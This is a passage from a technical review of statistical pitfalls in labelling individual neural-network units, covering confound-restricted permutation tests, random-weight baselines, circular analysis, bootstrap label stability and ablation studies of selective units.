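Passing the test shows that activation and label are related in the probing dataset, but not why, so a unit that detects grass can pass the test for cows. In the earlier example, 70 percent of cow pictures and 10 percent of the others contained grass, so the grass unit's class means differed by 0.6. With 100 pictures of each kind, the difference after a shuffle is typically within about 0.07 of zero, so none of 999 shuffles will come close to 0.6. The low p-value is correct because the unit does respond more to the cow pictures on average.

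A restricted permutation test can account for the grass. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) describes this test for algorithms that predict an outcome. The researcher shuffles labels only among cases with the same value of the confound. This breaks any direct link between label and data but keeps the indirect link through the confound. For the cow pictures, the researcher would shuffle "cow" and "other" separately among the 80 pictures with grass and the 120 without, so 70 of the pictures with grass are still labeled "cow".

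| What activates the unit | Real gap | Average gap, ordinary shuffles | Average gap, restricted shuffles | p, ordinary | p, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Cows | 1.0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Cows and grass, half each | 0.8 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The grass unit fails because it outputs the same number for every picture in a group, so restricted shuffles cannot change its gap. The other two units pass because they respond more to cows than to other things on the same background. A unit can pass even when "cow" is an incomplete label for it, as with the third unit, where half of the response comes from grass.

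*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) uses the average score under restricted shuffling to measure how much confounding an algorithm has learned. This interpretation doesn't work for single units. The cow unit ignores grass but still averages 0.375, because most of the grassy pictures show cows. For a single unit, the average shows how large a gap the confound could produce by itself, given how the unit responds to each group of pictures.

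The restricted test requires several things that an ordinary shuffle does not:

- **A label for the confound on every picture.** Two confounds need a group for each combination, so three kinds of background and four levels of brightness make twelve groups.
- **Both classes in the same group.** A group that contains only cows gives the shuffle nothing to exchange. If six pictures, three cows and three others, form the only mixed group, there are just 20 possible arrangements, and the p-value cannot fall meaningfully below 0.05 however many shuffles the researcher runs.
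- **Narrow groups.** Blueness varies continuously, so the researcher has to divide it into bands. If "20 to 60 percent blue" is one band, aeroplanes may still be bluer than birds within it, and a unit that responds to blue can pass.

Like the two-by-two table and the regression, the test covers only the confounds that the researcher recorded.

### What an untrained network controls for

An untrained network serves a different purpose. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". They measure how much training adds to what the network's design and the fitting procedure already provide. For class means, the three baselines differ as follows:

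| Baseline | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle | Every link between pictures and classes | The unit's activations and the class sizes |
| Restricted shuffle | The link between pictures and classes within each background | The link between class and background |
| Untrained network | Everything the network learned | The pictures, their real labels and the network's design |

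Random filters still respond to edges and to patches of light and dark, which differ between classes, so a unit in an untrained network can have a real class preference and pass a permutation test. Zhang and Wu's untrained network even had more number-selective units than the trained one.

As in the watermark comparison, the researcher has to compare whole layers, using a summary such as the average index or the share of units that pass a test. After computing this summary for the trained network and for B random ones, the researcher calculates the p-value with the same formula as before, with random networks in place of shuffles. Twenty random networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. A conclusion about training in general requires several trained networks, because one supports a conclusion only about itself.

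The baseline also depends on how the researcher builds the random networks. They can draw new weights or, like Jang and colleagues, shuffle the trained ones, which keeps the mix of large and small values. Many networks also rescale their activations using averages stored during training. An untrained network has only default values for these averages unless the researcher sets them from sample pictures. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) compared both kinds of network with human brain scans and found that which kind looked better depended on a choice about normalisation.

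Higher selectivity than in untrained networks shows that learning contributed to the result, but the network may have learned something other than the named object. For example, training on cow pictures could produce a grass unit that is far more selective for those pictures than any unit in a random network.

### Face-selective units without training

The best-known results on untrained image networks concern faces. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and recorded the same 43,264-unit layer as Cheon and colleagues. They used 200 greyscale pictures each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, and matched the classes in brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other class (p < 0.001).

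Baek and colleagues found an average of 250 such units per network, or 0.58 percent, across 100 random networks. They did not correct for the number of units, but as in Cheon and colleagues' study, chance would produce at most about 22, too few to explain the result. The first two layers had almost none, and the percentage rose with depth.

These units also responded more to faces than to other objects in four sets of face images that were not used to select them. On average, they were about as selective as 158 neurons recorded in monkeys, although a second statistical test found that the two distributions differed.

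Baek and colleagues used two kinds of control image to test whether the units were responding only to parts of faces, such as eyes, or to skin-like texture. Scrambled faces contain the same small patches in different places. Texforms keep the texture of a face but not its overall form. The units responded significantly more to intact faces than to either control, and they responded no more to the controls than to other objects. The texforms are the stronger test because the researchers had used scrambled faces to choose the units. Local parts and texture are therefore poor explanations for the preference.

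Baek and colleagues also found selective units for categories other than faces. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes they tested, 39 had such units, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower.

### Innate selectivity or simple layout?

Baek and colleagues interpret the face units as a possible origin of innate face perception. Random connections might give a newborn brain a rough preference for faces, which experience would then sharpen. They cite studies that found broadly tuned face neurons in infant monkeys and a preference for face-like objects in infant primates. They don't claim that the face units are equivalent to the face neurons in adult brains, and they leave open whether genes would have to set up the random wiring.

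Alternatively, the units may respond to a simple arrangement of light and dark, such as a pale oval with dark patches in its upper half. Brightness, contrast, size and position were the same across classes, but layout was not. Scrambled faces and texforms do not test this explanation because both destroy the layout along with the face. The units also responded less to upside-down faces, but this fits either explanation because turning a face over moves the dark patches.

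Some of the evidence in the paper favours the layout explanation. The classes with the most selective units tended to have simple shapes and pictures that clustered together in the network's activity (the correlation between clustering and the number of units was 0.585), as Cheon and colleagues also found with computer-generated objects. Baek and colleagues conclude that selectivity may arise because an object has a relatively simple configuration. They also reconstructed each unit's preferred image and found that it resembled a face, but they measured the resemblance pixel by pixel, so a pale oval with dark patches would also score well.

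The two readings are partly compatible. A newborn animal might find faces well enough with a detector for pale ovals, so a simple response to layout could still be useful. But the labels "face" and "pale oval with dark patches" lead to different predictions about the unit. Testing these units on blurred faces, or on objects with a face-like layout such as the front of a car, would help decide between the labels. Until someone does, the layout label is safer, because it assumes less and also explains why gazanias have selective units.

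Shu, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that some units in untrained networks respond to different levels of facial beauty in computer-generated faces. Claiming an innate sense of beauty goes much further than claiming a preference for a layout. Generated faces that differ in beauty may also differ in smoothness or shading, which random filters can pick up.

Training changed the face units in a way that complicates the baseline. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on three sets of images:

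| Training images | Selectivity of face units, compared with untrained networks |
|---|---|
| ImageNet classes without recognisable faces | Lower |
| All of ImageNet, which shows faces but has no "face" class | Lower |
| All of ImageNet plus a class of faces | Higher |

Even networks trained with the face class had fewer face-selective units than untrained ones, although the units were sharper and detected faces better. Training on faces thus seems to have reduced face selectivity as measured by the number of units, but increased it as measured by their sharpness. A researcher should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results. Lado (2025) examines how consistent many such measures are, using face selectivity in deep networks as the example.

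### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of regions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, uses "dead salmon" to describe any analysis that still produces an explanation when the system contains nothing to explain. It argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives such as random weights.

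Its simplest example uses BERT with random weights. Some of the main patterns of activity in each layer correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive. The paper acknowledges that these correlations would not be significant after an ordinary correction for multiple tests.

The harder cases involve probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a layer's activations. On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only those on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The random networks did well because much of the information was already in the words. Comparing the probes only with guessing would wrongly attribute all of that information to the network.

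A trained network that does no better than this baseline may still contain the information. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, and it also applies to face-selective units, which can carry information about faces whether or not learning produced it. Trained networks do sometimes beat the baseline. In the language model Pythia-160m, a probe for the location of place names did clearly better on the final layers than on the same layers with random weights.

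Besides random weights, the alternatives that the paper recommends include shuffled labels, networks with a single randomised block, and partly trained networks, each of which suits a different question. The paper also warns that beating a baseline is a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same data. For example, the grass unit's class means fit both "responds to cows" and "responds to grass".

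The paper's experiments all use language models, so its argument about image units rests mainly on results like those of Baek and colleagues. It does not recommend formal tests for exploratory work, where a researcher is still looking for hypotheses. That exception would cover class means used only to draw up a shortlist, as in Flovik's study.

Some researchers think that better methods will solve the problem without a new statistical framework. The paper replies that many of the improvements have already been statistical remedies, such as limiting the power of probes or adding random baselines. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) supports both sides to some extent. Its method searches language models for readable features. When the weights were random, it found none in two of the three models, and in the third its unsupervised search produced a single feature made up of unrelated words.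 False discoveries in random networks are therefore avoidable, but the random baseline was needed to show that this method avoids them.

Another proposal is to test whether a finding holds for new cases. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated song lyrics about interpretability from 2026, calls this the best defence against spurious results and reports that structure found in random networks does not generalise in any meaningful way. That report is based on methods that search a language model's activity for a pattern, where a flexible search can fit the examples it was given. The face units in untrained networks did generalise, keeping their preference on four new sets of faces. New images can expose a preference that arose by chance, but a random filter that responds to a pale oval will also respond to it in new photographs.

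## Testing a label on held-out and independent images

Testing a unit on new images can show that its preference arose by chance, but only if those images were not used to choose the unit or its label. Measuring a preference on the images that suggested it is a form of circular analysis, also known as double dipping.

### Choosing and measuring on the same images

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives an example from neuroscience in which researchers record many neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then split the neurons by their initial activity and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones became quieter. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because a neuron that was unusually quiet by chance will probably be closer to its average next time. The paper cites *Circular analysis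 in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2009) for the term "double dipping".

Class averaging becomes circular when a researcher picks the class with the highest mean and then cites that mean, or the selectivity index based on it, as evidence of a preference. The same goes for picking the most selective unit, the best layer or the threshold that gives the highest precision. Makin and Orban de Xivry accept selection if the result is statistically independent of the selection rule when there is no real effect. A permutation test that repeats the search after every shuffle is also safe.

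Circularity can be hard to notice. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* mentions an early study that openly chose its time windows after inspecting the recordings, but more often researchers spend months alternating between looking at data and testing it, and lose track of which came first. Someone who browses the top images of 2,000 units, spots a promising dog unit and then computes its index on the same photographs is also testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it.

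### Splitting the images in two

The simplest remedy is to choose on one half of the images and measure on the other:

1. Divide the pictures in each class at random into halves A and B.
2. On half A, find the class with the highest mean, and make any other choices, such as the threshold.
3. On half B, compute H, the mean of the chosen class, and R, the average over the other classes. Keep the chosen class even if another one now has a higher mean.
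4. Swap the halves, choosing on B and measuring on A.
5. Average the two results.

If the earlier unit with no preference, whose standard deviation equals its mean, is tested on ten classes of ten pictures, each half has five pictures per class. Choosing the class and measuring the index on half A gives an expected value of about 0.29. On half B, the chosen class is no different from any other, so H − R is 0 on average. A single index on half B typically differs from 0 by about 0.24, and the average over both directions by about 0.19, so negative scores are normal. Discarding them or raising them to zero would keep only the positive errors and bring back the upward bias.

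The index itself averages slightly less than zero, about −0.05 for this unit, because its formula is lopsided. If R is 1, a chosen class whose mean is 0.45 too high scores 0.18, but one whose mean is 0.45 too low scores −0.29. For units that rarely respond, the effect is severe. Suppose there are 1,000 classes of 50 pictures, and a unit with no preference is active on 1 percent of them:

| | Pictures in the chosen class that activate the unit | Index |
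|---|---|---|
| Half A, used to choose the class | Typically 3 of 25 | About 0.85 |
| Half B, used to measure it | None, 78% of the time | −0.64 on average |

The index is −1 when no picture in the chosen class activates the unit. The difference H − R still averages 0, so it is a better measure for such units.

Splitting leaves fewer pictures for choosing the class. Suppose a unit's true mean is 1.5 for dogs and 1 for each of nine other classes, again with a standard deviation of 1. With five pictures per class in half A, dogs have the highest mean there only about 38 percent of the time. The expected value of H − R on half B is then about 0.15, although the true difference for dogs is 0.5. The two halves may also yield different classes, in which case the averaged score describes neither label. Researchers should therefore report whether the halves agreed. If the unit had no preference among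 ten equally large classes, they would agree 10 percent of the time.

### Near-duplicates across the halves

A split is only useful if the halves are independent. Consecutive frames of a video, or several crops of one photograph, are nearly the same picture. If they are in different halves, half B partly repeats the chance differences in half A. For the unit with ten pictures per class, the false difference between H and R on half A is about 0.77. If half of the pictures in B are copies of pictures in A, the expected false difference on B is about 0.38.

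Pseudoreplication means treating observations as independent when they are not. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 percent. For images, the solution is to group pictures from the same video, scene or original photograph and assign each whole group to one half of the data.

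### How often a label changes across resamples

Splitting tests one label, but a researcher may also want to know which other labels the same data could have produced. The bootstrap method of Yan and colleagues turns the results of many resamples into a set of candidate labels:

1. Draw pictures at random from the probing dataset, returning each one before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. A sample contains about 63 percent of the original pictures on average, some of them more than once.
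2. Label the unit using this sample.
3. Repeat until there are 100 labels.
4. Add labels to the set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 samples.

If 60 samples give "dog", 25 "wolf", 11 "fur" and 4 "cat", the set is dog, wolf and fur.

Yan and colleagues used resampling to compare Network Dissection with CLIP-Dissect. In this comparison, they counted how many labels it took to cover 90 percent of the samples:

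| Network | Most common label, Network Dissection | Most common label, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed, Network Dissection | Labels needed, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 67% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Vision transformer | 91% | 51% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 28% | 54% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Network Dissection's labels were more stable on the first two networks. Yan and colleagues suggest that information about where in the image a unit is active makes the labels more stable, but this doesn't explain why they were less stable on ConvNeXt. CLIP-Dissect gave more abstract labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding".

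A stable label can still be wrong, since a method that called every unit "dog" would be perfectly stable. But instability is a useful warning, and checking for it takes little extra computation because the network has to process each picture only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 resamples added about 30 percent to the running time.

### Can resamples stand in for new datasets?

Yan and colleagues also give a guarantee that the set contains the right label. They assume that the right label is on the list and that its true score beats every other label's by some margin. Their Theorem 3.1 then limits p, the chance that a single dataset produces the wrong label. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent trials, each with an error rate of at most p. If the set accounts for k runs, the published bound is

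chance that the set contains the right label ≥ Σ C(100, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(100 − i), for i from 0 to 99 − k

Here C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs are wrong. The sum is the chance of at most 99 − k errors, which is 44 percent for k = 95 and p = 0.05. For a set that accounts for all 100 runs, the sum has no terms and the guarantee is 0. That cannot be intended, since adding labels to a set never makes it less likely to contain the right one. The last line of the proof also swaps p and 1 − p.

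The argument supports a much stronger bound. If the right label is missing from the set, at least k runs must have been wrong, so the sum should run from 0 to k − 1. This raises the guarantee to almost 100 percent in the same example.

But correcting the formula does not make the trials independent. The error rate p applies to a fresh dataset drawn from the population, whereas the procedure resamples one dataset, so every run shares that dataset's sampling error. Suppose a unit responds equally to dogs and cats, and these are the only candidate labels. On 100 fresh datasets, each label would win about 50 times, and neither would realistically win 95. On 100 resamples of one dataset, the label that was ahead in the original tends to keep winning. If the class means are roughly normal, every number of wins from 0 to 100 is about equally likely across such datasets. One label will then win at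 least 95 runs for about 12 percent of datasets, and the set will leave out the other. The theorem excludes exact ties, but near-ties behave much the same way.

Running more bootstrap resamples adds no new pictures, so treating them as independent trials is pseudoreplication. If 10,000 runs were independent, at least one would almost certainly give the right label, even if a single dataset gave the wrong one nine times out of ten. Resamples of the same pictures don't support that conclusion. The bootstrap does show how much a label depends on which pictures happened to be in the dataset. To get independent trials from 50,000 pictures, a researcher could divide them into ten separate sets of 5,000 and label the unit on each, although each label would then be based on fewer pictures.

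### Does a ranking of neurons settle?

In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how stable neuron rankings are in language models. Their method, RACE, scores each neuron by its average contribution to its layer's output on a given kind of text, minus a penalty for uncertainty. They ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B using 378 Python programming tasks, then repeated the ranking with fewer tasks and compared the top 1 percent of neurons in each layer.

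These figures are for the MLP layers, which have 9,728 neurons each, so the top 1 percent is about 97 neurons. Overlap is intersection over union:

| Tasks | Overlap with the full ranking | Approximate number of the 97 neurons in common | Correlation from shared tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 71 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 81 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 87 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 93 | 0.89 |

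The last column is a calculation that the paper does not include. Each smaller set of tasks is part of the full 378, so the comparison partly uses the same measurements twice. Even if the neurons did not differ at all, their average scores on n tasks and on all 378 would have a correlation of √(n / 378). The overlap at 10 tasks is therefore good evidence that many of the top neurons stand out after only a few tasks, but we can learn little from the overlap at 300. Comparing two separate sets of 100 tasks would be a fairer test.

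Ten tasks also provide more data than ten pictures, because Wang and colleagues scored every token (a word or part of a word) that the model generated, about 260 per task. The ranking isn't based on class means either, so these numbers don't show how many pictures are needed for an image unit.

Wang and colleagues also tested their selection of neurons on a separate collection of tasks. They switched off the top 1 percent of MLP neurons in each layer, except those that also ranked highly on ordinary Wikipedia text. Accuracy fell from 84 to 1 percent on HumanEval+, another set of Python tasks, but stayed at about 82 percent on a general-knowledge test. The selection therefore carried over to new programming tasks, which the overlap figures alone could not show.

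### Held-out images keep the confounds

A random split protects against chance error but not confounding. Cow pictures will include grass about equally often in both halves, so the grass unit described earlier will look like a cow unit in both.

A second set of images is a stronger test if its makers chose or produced the pictures differently. These invented sets show how much the difference can matter:

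| Test images | Cow pictures with grass | Other pictures with grass | Gap for a grass unit | Gap for a cow unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out half | 70% | 10% | 0.6 | 1 |
| Another collection of farm photographs | 65% | 15% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pictures chosen to balance the grass | 40% | 40% | 0 | 1 |

The farm photographs come from a new source but have almost the same confound, so the grass unit would pass again. A researcher should list the likely confounds before collecting a second set, then check that they are not correlated with the class in the new pictures.

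A failure on the second set is harder to interpret. If a unit prefers cows in photographs but not in drawings, it may respond to grass, or to cows only when they have realistic texture. Testing on several sets that each differ from the first in a different way can help distinguish these explanations.

### Emotions in two sets of pictures

*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, the 2024 study mentioned earlier, tested VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, on greyscale versions of two collections of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. The study kept a channel only if it preferred the same emotion in both collections.

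A channel with no preference would match by chance about one time in three, so the number of matches must be compared with a baseline. In every layer, more channels matched than expected from the overlap between two random sets of channels, and the excess was larger in deeper layers. From the fifth layer onwards, the trained network also had more matching channels than one with random weights.

This is good evidence that many of the preferences depend on something the two collections share, but that shared property may not be emotion. If pleasant pictures are brighter in both collections, a channel that responds to brightness will pass the test. Using greyscale images rules out colour as the explanation, but not brightness, texture or the presence of particular objects.

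The study also gave the network a new output layer for emotion recognition and tested whether these channels affected its performance. Setting them to zero in the most affected layer reduced the F1 score for unpleasant pictures in one collection from 0.62 to 0.13. Setting the same number of random channels to zero had almost no effect, so choosing the most affected layer cannot explain a fall that large.

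Strengthening the channels raised F1 scores by only 0.02 to 0.07, and circularity is a bigger concern here. These are the largest gains across layers, and the study used the boost strength that worked best in each layer. It had already dropped the least selective 20 percent of channels, a cut-off it chose by how much strengthening the remaining channels improved recognition.

### Category preferences in networks and brains

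Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, applied a similar check to 35 trained networks. They chose units by their responses to a set of greyscale pictures that neuroscientists use to find category-selective brain regions. The set has 288 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures. A face unit had to respond more to faces than to every other category, with t > 7. The t value is the difference between two means divided by the standard error of that difference. With 288 pictures in each of two categories, t > 7 requires the means to differ by more than about 0.58 standard deviations.

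Such a unit would almost never arise by chance, even in a layer with tens of thousands of units. The second set, 320 pictures of faces, bodies, scenes and objects, therefore tested mainly whether the preference depended on the particular pictures in the first set. In every trained network, the chosen units also responded more to their preferred category in the second set. But Dipani and Ratan Murty averaged the responses over all the chosen units before testing them, so some individual units may have lost their preference.

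None of 20 untrained networks met the criterion across faces, bodies and scenes. Some units qualified when the threshold was lowered to t > 3, but their preferences did not hold consistently in the new pictures. Baek and colleagues, however, had found face units in untrained networks that kept their preference in four new sets of images. The disagreement comes partly from the thresholds, since Baek and colleagues' criterion required a difference of only about a third of a standard deviation. The stricter study is good evidence against strong category preferences in untrained networks, but weaker evidence against slight ones.

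When Dipani and Ratan Murty chose units again using frames from colour videos, they got very different units from the same layers. The overlap was lower than between units chosen on two random halves of one set. This comparison may overstate the difference, because the video set contains five frames from each video. If a split put frames from the same video into both halves, the halves would agree more than independent pictures would.

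Units that pass the test on both held-out and independent images can still differ in what they respond to. On 515 photographs of everyday scenes, average responses in the brain's face area correlated at 0.98 between people, after correction for measurement noise. The correlation between the brain's face area and the face units of the best-matching network was 0.32 lower.

To find out what caused such differences, Dipani and Ratan Murty first compared one person with one network. They then tested their ideas on seven other people, ten other networks and new photographs. The networks' face units responded much more strongly to human faces than to animal faces, and this difference was larger than in the brain. They found little support for a similar idea about human and animal bodies. For units like these, "human face" may be a better label than "face". A researcher who revises a label after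 seeing the second set of images needs a third set to test the new label.

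## Whether the preferred class shows what the network uses a neuron for

If a unit responds most to dogs, including on new and independent images, and the dogs themselves cause the response, then the label "dog" describes what activates the unit. But the unit's role also depends on what later layers do with its output.

For units in the last hidden layer, the role is easy to work out. Each unit multiplies its activation by a separate weight for each class and adds the result to that class's score. The network answers with the class that has the highest score. Here are three invented units that all output 6 for dogs and 0 for everything else:

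| Weight to "dog" | Weight to "wolf" | Weight to every other class | Effect on a dog picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Favours "dog" over every other class |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | Makes "wolf" less likely, but doesn't help to tell dogs from cats |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Raises every score by 6, so the answer stays the same |

The three units have the same class means, so averaging cannot distinguish them. In earlier layers, a unit's output passes through many other units before it reaches the class scores, so its outgoing weights no longer reveal its role. To find that role, researchers have to change the unit's output and observe the effect.

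### Switching a unit off

The usual method is ablation. A researcher sets the unit's activation to zero for every picture, leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and measures how much the accuracy falls or the loss rises. The loss is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability.

Ablation can miss a unit's role when other units carry the same information. Suppose two units each output 6 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and the network answers "dog" whenever their sum is above 4. Turning off either unit changes no answers, because the sum for a dog is still 6, but with both off the network never answers "dog". Testing the units one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters.

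Setting a unit to zero can also give it an abnormal value. If a unit outputs between 9 and 11 for every picture, an output of 0 gives later layers an input they never received in training, and the resulting mistakes may have little to do with the information the unit carries. Setting the unit to its average of 10 would remove only the differences between pictures.

But setting a unit to its average output can do more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos and colleagues found this for channels in networks trained on CIFAR-10, so they used zero. One possible reason is that many units output 0 for most pictures. For example, a unit that outputs 20 for 5 percent of pictures and 0 for the rest averages 1. Setting it to 0 changes its output for only 5 percent of pictures, while setting it to 1 changes its output for every picture, to a value the unit never produces.

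Morcos and colleagues tested whether units with a high class selectivity index matter more. They ablated units in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's index and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

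Depth alone could produce a negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by removing it, because selectivity rises with depth and removing early units does more harm. However, the correlations within single layers followed a similar pattern. In the CIFAR-10 network, early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may harm a network, and that studying them to understand the network may be misleading.

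### Overall accuracy and single classes

Removing a unit that matters only for dogs can lower the average accuracy over hundreds of classes only slightly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained on ImageNet and on the scene photographs in Places365.

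Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 points for "bedroom". Overall accuracy averages over 365 classes, so those two losses lower it by only (23 + 15) / 365 = 0.1 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for at least one class.

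Picking the worst-affected class introduces the same bias as picking the highest class mean. Suppose removing a unit changes whether the network classifies a picture correctly for 5 percent of pictures, with as many gains as losses. With the 200 test pictures per class that Zhou and colleagues had for Places, the worst-affected of 365 classes would lose about 5 points of accuracy by chance. With their 50 pictures per class for ImageNet, the worst-affected of 1,000 classes would lose about 11. A 10-point loss is therefore decent evidence of a role in the Places network, but weak evidence in the ImageNet one.

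To control for this problem, Zhou and colleagues also switched off random weighted sums of a layer's units, one sum at a time. The worst-affected class lost less accuracy than it did when they removed single units, even though chance could inflate both figures equally. The kinds of class affected are also hard to explain by chance. For example, removing a unit that responds to beds should make bedrooms harder to recognize, since bedroom scenes usually contain a bed.

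Zhou and colleagues also found that overall accuracy fell less when they removed units that were more selective. But removing these units caused a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class, so selectivity does give some information about a unit's role.

To test whether a unit's preferred class is also its worst-affected class, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-affected class from the unit's selectivity for all 365 classes. On units from two networks that the classifier had not seen, it was right 38 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for guessing. Some of the errors may come from noise in identifying the worst-affected class. The preferred class alone might predict less well, because the classifier could also learn indirect links, for example that a unit whose preferred class is hotel rooms matters most for bedrooms.

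How much one unit matters also depends on training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, greatly reduced the harm that removing any single unit did to the class it affected most. Morcos and colleagues compared 200 networks of the same design and found that the five most accurate on new pictures were less affected by losing units than the five least accurate. Two networks could therefore have units with the same class means but depend on them to very different degrees. Even within one network, some units matter to most classes, some to a few and some to none, according to *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019).

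### Removing the snow unit

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to VGG-16, also trained on Places. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the class "ski resort". The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Feucht and Bau's (2024) course page, *Neuron Interpretation*, puts the accuracy loss from removing the snow unit alone at 9–10%, presumably in percentage points.

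The text of the original study gives these results for groups of units:

| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Scores in the middle column weight ski resorts and other scenes equally, so guessing scores 50 percent. This makes the losses look smaller than those in the study of the bed unit. If the network almost never called another scene a ski resort, a score of 81.4 percent would mean it recognised about 63 percent of ski resorts, and a score of 64.0 percent about 28 percent. On the same assumption, a 9–10 point loss from the snow unit would mean the network missed an extra 18 to 20 of every 100 ski resorts.

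Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training pictures and measured the damage from removing them on separate validation pictures, so choosing the most important units did not inflate the results. The pattern also held beyond ski resorts. Removing the 20 most important units for each class reduced the average score for that class to 53.0 percent.

These results support the label "snow" better than "ski resort". A researcher who averaged the snow unit's activation over scene classes would have to name it after one snowy scene, although its output could help the network recognize several. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a single visual concept tended to be important to many classes, so the preferred class identifies only one of their uses.

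Researchers can also test the role of units by forcing them on. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues turned on 20 units associated with doors. This added a door to a building, often in place of a window, but almost never added one to a tree or the sky. So even in a generator, where a unit's activation helps to produce the picture, the effect depends on the activations of other units.

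Testing neurons in groups can also reveal roles that ablating them one at a time misses. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that silencing groups of face-selective units impaired recognition, with larger losses for images that activated the units more strongly (the correlation between activation and change in recognition was −0.61). In language models, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found no task in which intervening on a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. But in the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons whose activations best matched a concept accounted for 80 percent of the causal effect.

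### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. It cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos changed what the network was trained to minimise:

training loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity index

Training lowers selectivity when α is negative, because selectivity then adds to the loss, and raises it when α is positive. The selectivity index was averaged within each convolutional layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units did not dominate.

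They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and repeated each setting 20 times:

| α | Average selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from α = 0 |

Accuracy fell only when the average index dropped below about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 kept its accuracy when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5 and lost about 2 points when it was reduced by a factor of 20. A network similar to VGG-16 lost half a point with a reduction by a factor of 5 and about 1 point with a factor of 10.

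Raising selectivity was much more harmful. In ResNet18, even the smallest increase that Leavitt and Morcos tried lowered accuracy significantly, and the largest brought it down to about 25 percent.

A network might satisfy the penalty without becoming less selective. For example, it could spread a preference for dogs over several units, so that no single unit has a high index but a weighted sum of them does. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they changed little. A network could also lower a unit's index by adding a constant to all its activations, which might account for part of the reduction.

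The experiment is strong evidence that these networks can classify well with much less selectivity in single units, but weaker evidence about the units in an ordinary network. A network trained under the penalty may solve the task differently, and an ordinary network may still rely on its selective units, such as the bed unit.

### Selective units in early training

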